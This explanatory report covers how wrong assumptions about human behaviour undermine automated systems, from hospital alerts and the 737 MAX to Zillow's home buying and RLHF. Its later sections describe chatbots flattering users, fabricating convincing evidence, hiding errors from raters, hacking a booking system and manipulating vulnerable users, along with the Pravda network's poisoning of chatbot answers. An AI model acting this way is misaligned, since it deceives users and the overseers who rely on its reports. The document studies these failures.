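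A nurse who checked every alert would have to investigate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, while ignoring the alerts would usually be right but would mean missing the 22 patients the system had correctly flagged. The bad predictions were a technical fault, and these figures don't show how often staff ignored the alerts. But a hospital that relied on staff to compensate for the fault was asking a lot of them. They saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out how inaccurate the system was.

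Staff responses to the same alarm can vary widely and change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of them and others almost none.

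The number of scans rose by 16% without slowing diagnosis, and patient mortality did not change. The drop in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned that the AI was reliable or that they had stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates look the same in both cases.

Hospitals and regulators often respond to such risks by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each decision. But the people who ignore the AI too often or defer to it too much are already in the loop, and more specific rules tend to reduce one of these errors while making the other worse. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to give a written reason for overriding an alert. Doctors who ignore alerts will respond to more of them, but those who already defer too much will have another reason to defer. Requiring a reason for accepting the AI's suggestion instead would have the opposite effects.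 In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, either rule would have applied both to the radiologists who rejected half of the AI's findings and to those who accepted nearly all of them.

Setting the alarm to sound less often involves a similar trade-off. Staff get fewer false alarms, but the alarm misses more cases, and its silence may reassure them. Training isn't a dependable remedy either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and mistakes planted in a language model's suggestions still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

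### A comparison from aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example from non-AI automation. Its MCAS system pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

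Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the NTSB in September 2019, examined how the company assessed that risk. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem, counter it immediately and follow a memorized procedure, which included cutting power to the motor that MCAS controlled. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

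Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it simulated only the unwanted movement, not the faults that could cause it. In real flights, a faulty sensor that activated MCAS also set off warnings. The captain's control column shook to signal a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

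In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In the last six minutes, the plane's MCAS software had pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew had countered it each time until the final few. The FAA then expanded the emergency procedure and instructed pilots to leave the motor that MCAS used to move the stabilizer off for the rest of the flight. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently turned the motor off but had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the plane level. The flight data suggest that they turned the motor back on shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board.

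The NTSB also looked at the Lion Air plane's previous flight, on which a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely. That captain turned the motor off, then on, then off again when the problem returned. The three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots.

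The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could set off, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers seeking approval for a new airliner design to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on test data or other technical validation (U.S. Code, *Title 49*). But this requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations. The agency aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardized the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls.

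The law is more definite about cockpit alerts. New designs need an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first, unless the manufacturer applied before the law passed. For the 737 MAX, Congress set separate deadlines that depended on approval of the largest model, the MAX 10, which the FAA certified in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Every new MAX will need approved safety enhancements from October 2027, and every MAX in service will need them from October 2029. Boeing's proposal for the MAX 10 included an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings (Federal Register notice, 2025). A crew that recognized a false stall warning could then silence it and concentrate on flying the plane.

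### A screening trial that tested people and AI together

AI can help experts when the people who introduce it test how experts will use it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and half to screening in which radiologists used AI.

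Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

The radiologists in this trial got more than a prediction to weigh as they saw fit. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the workflow:

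1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score, but they first read the images without the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
4. They then looked at the marks, which the system showed only for scores of 8 or more, about 30% of examinations.
5. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

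Several of these choices address the errors described above. The researchers limited the marks because too many could distract readers or lead to false positives. Reading the images first lets radiologists form their own opinion, and the instruction about the riskiest 1% makes it harder to dismiss the strongest warnings. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

More importantly, the trial tested the whole workflow in an ordinary screening program, measuring how many cancers sixteen radiologists found when they used it. If the radiologists had neglected the AI's advice or deferred to it too much, any effect on cancer detection would have been part of the result. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled, with a minimum acceptable detection rate. The workflow passed the check and had reduced the number of readings by 44%.

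The trial tested all of these choices together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The task may also have been easier to share with a machine. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when an expert can easily check its advice, as a radiologist can by looking at the spot it marked, but this remains untested. The idea is consistent with a colonoscopy trial in his review, in which AI prompts raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40% to 55%.

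A different workflow has also done well. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not bias their initial judgments. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This workflow outperformed conventional reading.

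All the radiologists in the Swedish trial worked at one center and used one AI product, so other hospitals may get different results. The radiologists' own results could also change as they get used to the AI, much as drivers' habits changed over a month with partial automation. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. But a hospital that adopts one of these workflows has reason to keep measuring its staff's performance with and without the AI.

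## Systems that assume honest or cooperative users

Radiologists and pilots generally want the systems they work with to succeed, but a system open to the public also has users with other goals. A designer who counts on their good faith can be wrong in two ways. Hostile users may deliberately feed the system bad input. Self-interested users may act honestly but still respond to the system's rules in ways that change what its data mean, as some Tesla drivers did when they learned to nudge the wheel to dismiss a reminder.

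### Hostile users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman. Within hours, Tay repeated users' racially and politically charged remarks and then produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A company spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", and Microsoft took Tay offline within a day.

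Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in a public apology that the company had prepared for many kinds of misuse of Tay. He said it had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, but had made a critical oversight about this particular attack. Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that about 40 million people in China were using.

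The user studies and XiaoIce's popularity were not good evidence of what would happen to Tay. People who volunteer to test a chatbot have little reason to organize against it, and a small organized group was enough to ruin Tay even if everyone else behaved well. Lee's post did not describe the flaw, so it is hard to judge how easily Microsoft could have foreseen the attack.

Attackers can also reach a chatbot without talking to it. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which had published millions of articles that few people read. NewsGuard concluded that the articles were meant for search engines and chatbots. When it asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Ordinary users would probably get such answers much less often,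 because NewsGuard deliberately chose claims the network had promoted. Still, a chatbot that searches the web depends on the assumption that publishers write for human readers.

### Strategic classification

People can game a system without wanting to harm it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with unread books, which makes the number a worse predictor of how well a child will do.

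Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people. "Contestant" knows the rule and can change their details from $x$ to $\Delta(x)$, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person will make any change that gets them accepted for a cost of less than 2. If $h(x)$ is the correct decision about the person's original details, Jury wants to maximize

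$$\Pr[f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)]$$

In other words, Jury wants the right decision about who people were before they adapted to the rule.

In a hypothetical example, a school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and any family will buy up to 50 more to get a place. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, it will admit every child whose family started with 50 or more, so it has to set the cutoff at 150 to admit only those whose families started with at least 100.

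Hardt and colleagues prove that a program can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind when the costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do for books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. It may also be hard to find a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that no efficient method can always find one.

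The researchers also tried their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They roughly estimated how difficult or self-defeating it would be for a spammer to alter each of 15 features. Writing more words is easy, but removing a link may defeat the purpose of the message. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimates were somewhat wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated the adaptation and assumed that spammers always made the best available change. Real spammers may be less calculating.

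### Performative prediction

Strategic classification needs a detailed model of what people want, what they know about the rule, and how much money or effort each change takes. Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs much less detail. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it assumes that the data shift smoothly when the predictive model changes, without specifying people's motives.

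A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who hears that they will probably do badly in an exam, stops studying and gets a lower grade. Feedback loops in recommender systems are another example. Home value estimates on the property website Zillow are also performative because they affect sale prices, according to *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023).

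Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining on the new data. If the process settles down, it does so at a performatively stable point, a model that is the best fit to the data its own use produces. In symbols, let $D(\theta)$ be the data that result from using a model with settings $\theta$, and let $\ell$ measure the model's error on a data point $z$. A stable model $\theta_S$ satisfies

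$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Retraining a stable model changes nothing. Whether repeated retraining reaches one depends largely on how strongly people respond to the predictions.

In a hypothetical example, an estimate of 100 leads to an average outcome of 100, and each one-point change in the estimate changes the average outcome by $s$ points. Retraining sets the next estimate equal to the latest average outcome. The table starts with an estimate of 110.

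| Response $s$ | Start | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 105 | 102.5 | 101.3 |
| 1.2 | 110 | 112 | 114.4 | 117.3 |
| −1.2 | 110 | 88 | 114.4 | 82.7 |

When people partly follow the estimate ($s$ = 0.5), the error halves each time and the estimates approach 100. When they overreact to it ($s$ = 1.2), the estimates diverge. Traffic forecasts can produce a negative response, because drivers avoid roads where they expect delays. If it is too strong, the forecasts swing ever more widely between too high and too low. In this example, retraining converges only if $s$ is between −1 and 1. The general theorem also requires the data to respond weakly enough to the model, as well as a well-behaved error measure. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on older data as well as the latest batch reaches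 a stable point in a broader class of problems.

A stable model can still be a bad one. Retraining fits a model to the current data without accounting for the possibility that a different model would have produced data that are easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the largest expected error. Even the most accurate model may not be good for the people it describes, since a prediction that a student will do poorly can come true by discouraging the student.

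### When sellers know more than the pricing model

Users can also make a model fail without changing anything about themselves, by choosing when to deal with it. Suppose, in another constructed example, that a company offers to buy homes that are each worth 100. Its pricing model is equally likely to be 5 too low or 5 too high, so half of its offers are 95, half are 105, and the average error is zero. But owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers of at least 100. The company therefore buys only at 105 and loses 5 on every purchase.

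This is adverse selection, in which the better-informed side accepts the deals that are bad for the other side. Testing the pricing model on all homes would not reveal the problem, because the model's errors average out across all homes but not across the ones the company buys.

Some owners will take less for a quick sale. If half of the owners offered 95 accept, the company gains 5 on each of those homes, but it still buys twice as many at 105 and loses an average of about 1.7 per home.

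### Why Zillow stopped buying homes

Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It used algorithms to help set cash offers, then renovated the homes and resold them. On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast up to $265 million in further losses.

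The company mainly blamed its inability to forecast home prices. On an earnings call that day, Zillow (2021) said the business had depended on accurate forecasts three to six months ahead. It had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its homes, but went from a profit of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Its forecasts had lagged behind rapidly rising prices early in the year, then overshot when the rise slowed. Zillow also blamed a shortage of renovation capacity, which made it hold homes for longer, and said it would have had to risk far more capital to become consistently profitable.

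Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, thinks adverse selection was part of the problem. He told Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, that an algorithm prices a home without seeing many of its flaws, so owners of bad homes are the keenest to accept its offer. An earlier paper he co-wrote had found signs of this across the industry. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies of this type avoided the homes that were hardest for a model to price and earned their lowest returns on difficult homes.

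Adverse selection cannot explain the closure by itself, because owners always had information the algorithm lacked, even in the quarter when Zillow made more than it had planned. But it could have made the forecasting errors more expensive. Many owners refuse an offer that is too low, so the company gains little from that error, but they readily accept one that is too high. The purchase figures fit this account: Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. However, Zillow had also decided to buy faster, and the renovation backlog slowed its sales.

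That decision is central to another explanation. Investors who are suing the company allege that under a program called "Project Ketchup", intended to catch up with competitors, managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. The allegations appear in court rulings that Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court, and they are not findings of fact. If the allegations are true, some of the overpayment was deliberate. In the constructed example, adding 7 to every offer would produce offers of 102 and 112. Every owner would accept, so there would be no adverse selection, but the company would lose 7 on the average home. Seru also says that Zillow bid above its own model's prices for standard homes, entered the market late, and bought homes that were harder to value.

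In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling its remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. This is some evidence against the idea that it had mostly bought homes with hidden flaws, although a strong market could have offset those flaws. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists the trial for September 2027, and the trial may show how far managers overrode the algorithm.

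On the current evidence, a wrong model of human behavior explains at most part of Zillow Offers' failure. Even if owners had accepted offers at random, the company would have overpaid when its forecasts were too high. Sellers' choices probably added to losses caused by the forecasts and perhaps by the company's managers.

### The cost of assuming the worst

A company can protect itself from adverse selection by offering less, but this also hurts honest sellers. In the example where half of the owners accept 95, cutting every offer by 6 makes each purchase profitable but reduces the share of owners who sell from three quarters to one quarter. Nobody who wants the full value of their home gets an acceptable offer. Buchak and colleagues find that low offers especially drive away owners of good homes, which leaves the company with a worse selection of homes. Zillow said that only about 10% of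 the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it, and that some of the others were annoyed.

The school with a cutoff of 150 has the same problem. A family with 120 books deserves a place by the school's own standard, but gets one only if it buys 30 more. Families that don't know the rule, or don't want to game it, lose out to families that game it.

Treating users as cheats can do much more damage when the system also punishes them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in people's claims, and the software could find someone guilty of fraud without staff review. People faced penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state took money from some people's wages and tax refunds. The state later re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that about 93% did not involve fraud.

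A discrepancy can come from an employer's mistake or a confusing form, and when cheating is rare, innocent causes can outnumber guilty ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claimants are cheating, and a program flags 90% of the cheats and 10% of everyone else. It will flag 18 cheats and 98 honest people, so 84% of the people it flags will be innocent. That error rate may be tolerable if a flag leads only to a request for another document, but it is much harder to defend if a flag leads straight to a fine.

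## Chatbots trained on people's ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a model of how people rate a chatbot's answers to infer from their ratings which answers they want. If that model is wrong, the ratings can mislead the developer, even though most raters have no reason to cheat.

### From paired answers to a reward model

A simple version of RLHF has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt.
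2. A person picks the answer they prefer.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score that predicts which one people will pick.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third step needs a formula that links scores to choices. Developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, in which $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers:

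$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, if people really choose this way, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best behavior. But this guarantee depends on three assumptions about raters: they share one set of values, so a single score per answer is enough; their errors are random and become rarer as the gap between two answers' scores grows; and they can see everything that makes an answer good or bad.

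### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give while chatting. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It finished releasing the update on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

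The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how the model used fresh data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Thumbs ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

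No pre-launch test specifically measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check on the new training signal because it relied on the same model of human behavior. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a chatbot that had learned to please its raters would probably pass. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but provided more independent evidence.

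Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early-access phase for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Considering long-term satisfaction could catch flattery that people later regret, but would miss flattery they continue to enjoy.

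### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy was common well before this update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

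To find out whether raters had encouraged chatbots to agree with users, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to predict from these comparisons which answer people had picked. Any one feature changed the probability that an answer was picked by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favored truthful answers.

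Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

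Users may not recognize sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, and considered the models that gave them more trustworthy and less biased.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this implies, and often justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. For HH-RLHF and two other datasets, they had an AI grader assess how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

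| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable. Raters in general don't seem to want flattery. But Chatbot Arena's users often rewarded agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Of the three groups, they are the most like ChatGPT users clicking a thumbs-up button. The datasets contain different conversations, so the raters aren't the only reason the results differ.

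If most users in a dataset are right, raters can be justified in preferring responses that agree with them. But a reward model trained on those ratings may learn to score agreement itself highly, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs to be corrected.

Ratings are only one source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistakes.

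### Approval without correctness

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because it is hard to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments.

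| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

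These results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious flaws they found in the code. The reward model never received the passage that a question was about, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The question-answering model received such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. In the programming task, the code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

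Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering experiments with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the shortened passages. The researchers did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment.

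The original numbers are best read as results from an extreme case, in which the reward model couldn't detect what mattered and the chatbot could learn little except how to persuade. The critics accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, co-led a study of how this could happen with feedback from users.

### Targeting users who are easy to influence

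*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some simulated users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the rest preferred sound advice.

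Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The training objective favors this because the total rating is highest when the chatbot gives each kind of user whatever that kind rewards. A developer who looked at average behavior would see little wrong. The chatbot trained with 2%
 such users also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

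The simulation made targeting easier than it might be in practice. The users' background descriptions suggested which of them were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on that exact cue. They didn't test this on real users, partly because doing so would be unethical. Paid raters are harder to target individually, since a chatbot usually has no information about who will rate its answer. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information it could use to target them.

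### Raters who see only part of the work

When a chatbot acts on a user's behalf, the user may see only the result. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagined asking an assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which she would not have done if she had known about the hacking.

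Lang and colleagues analyze a simpler case, in which an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. In a constructed example, a failed installation is worth −5 to the rater if the log shows the error and −8 if the assistant hides it, because the rater doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the log doesn't mention the software, the assistant could have hidden a failure or never tried to install it, and not trying is worth 0. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, the rater values that log at 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6.

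The rater therefore prefers the log that omits the error to the one that shows it, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors. A rater would prefer the log that shows the error only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

Suspicious raters create the opposite problem. If they assume the assistant skipped a task whenever the log doesn't mention it, the assistant can get better ratings by filling the log with details they don't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

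The paper calls the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. It proves that if partial information leads RLHF to settle on behavior that isn't the best, that behavior must involve at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same actions always produce the same log, and that raters follow the Boltzmann formula based on what they believe happened, though real raters also make other mistakes.

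### Modeling what raters believe

A program given the rater's beliefs could correct for them. In the constructed example, if it were given the 20% figure and the value of 0 for skipping the installation, it could calculate that a rating of −1.6 implies a value of −8 for a hidden failure. It would then train the assistant to show its errors.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version given the rater's beliefs on four simulated variants of the installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and the version given the beliefs chose the best action in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings left some values undetermined. For instance, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so one can't infer from the ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression.

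Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every step of a complex task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. A rating is then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{\text{features}} (\text{how strongly the rater believes the feature is present}) \times (\text{its value})$$

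The example of the hand comes from an early RLHF experiment. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was gripping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. A program with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs would treat their approval as approval of gripping, and would train the robot to grip the ball.

Lang and Forré prove that the belief model can be inexact, provided it is flexible enough to represent any values and ratings that the true model allows, and the beliefs it describes vary enough to separate the value of one feature from another. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but have not tested this. Developers would still need a way to tell whether the model was flexible enough without knowing which features raters have in mind.

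### What one score hides when raters disagree

Raters who see everything and never make mistakes can still mislead a developer if they want different things. In another constructed example, 100 raters compare answers A and B. A is better by 1 for 60 raters and worse by 5 for the other 40, and each rater picks the answer that is better for them. To match this 60–40 split, the reward model scores A above B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But giving everyone A instead of B changes the average outcome by (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 5) = −1.4.

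The ratings would be the same if the 40 lost only 0.1 each, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. A would then be the better answer on average. Random errors would help here, because people with less at stake make more of them. With the original losses, if every rater followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, only 44% would pick A, and the score would favor B by 0.24.

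*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't available to the reward model. In its example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. Siththaranjan et al. also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone.

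They also prove that with several answers, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of RLHF, which can pass over an answer that wins every head-to-head comparison.

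B may well be a sensible compromise, but it wins only because C was among the options. The 60 could also get A chosen by falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a wider range where raters seem to disagree. They tested it on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which for the reward model. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. The best version of the new method cut this to 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

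The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range of possible scores. Without this step, the new method preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary one did. A developer could also use the new method to learn that raters disagree about A and B, but not that 40 of them lose 5.

Personalization is another response to differing values, and OpenAI promised more of it after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But personalization can make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Including a conversation with a different user also raised it.

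### Experts, principles, AI raters and checkable tasks

Developers have several ways to rely less on ordinary raters. Each removes or weakens an assumption behind RLHF but keeps others.

| Change | Assumption it removes or weakens | Assumptions it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Ordinary people can recognize a good answer | Experts see the relevant work, have no shared bias and want the same things as users |
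| Written principles | Raters share one set of values | The principles are right, and raters can see when an answer breaks them |
| AI raters | People have the time and attention to judge every answer | The AI rater has no consistent bias and sees what matters |
| Checkable tasks | Raters can tell whether an answer is correct | The check covers everything people want from the answer |

Expert testers noticed something off about the GPT-4o update that the trial with users did not reveal. But an expert who reads only the log will also miss a hidden error, and expertise in a subject doesn't settle disagreements about values.

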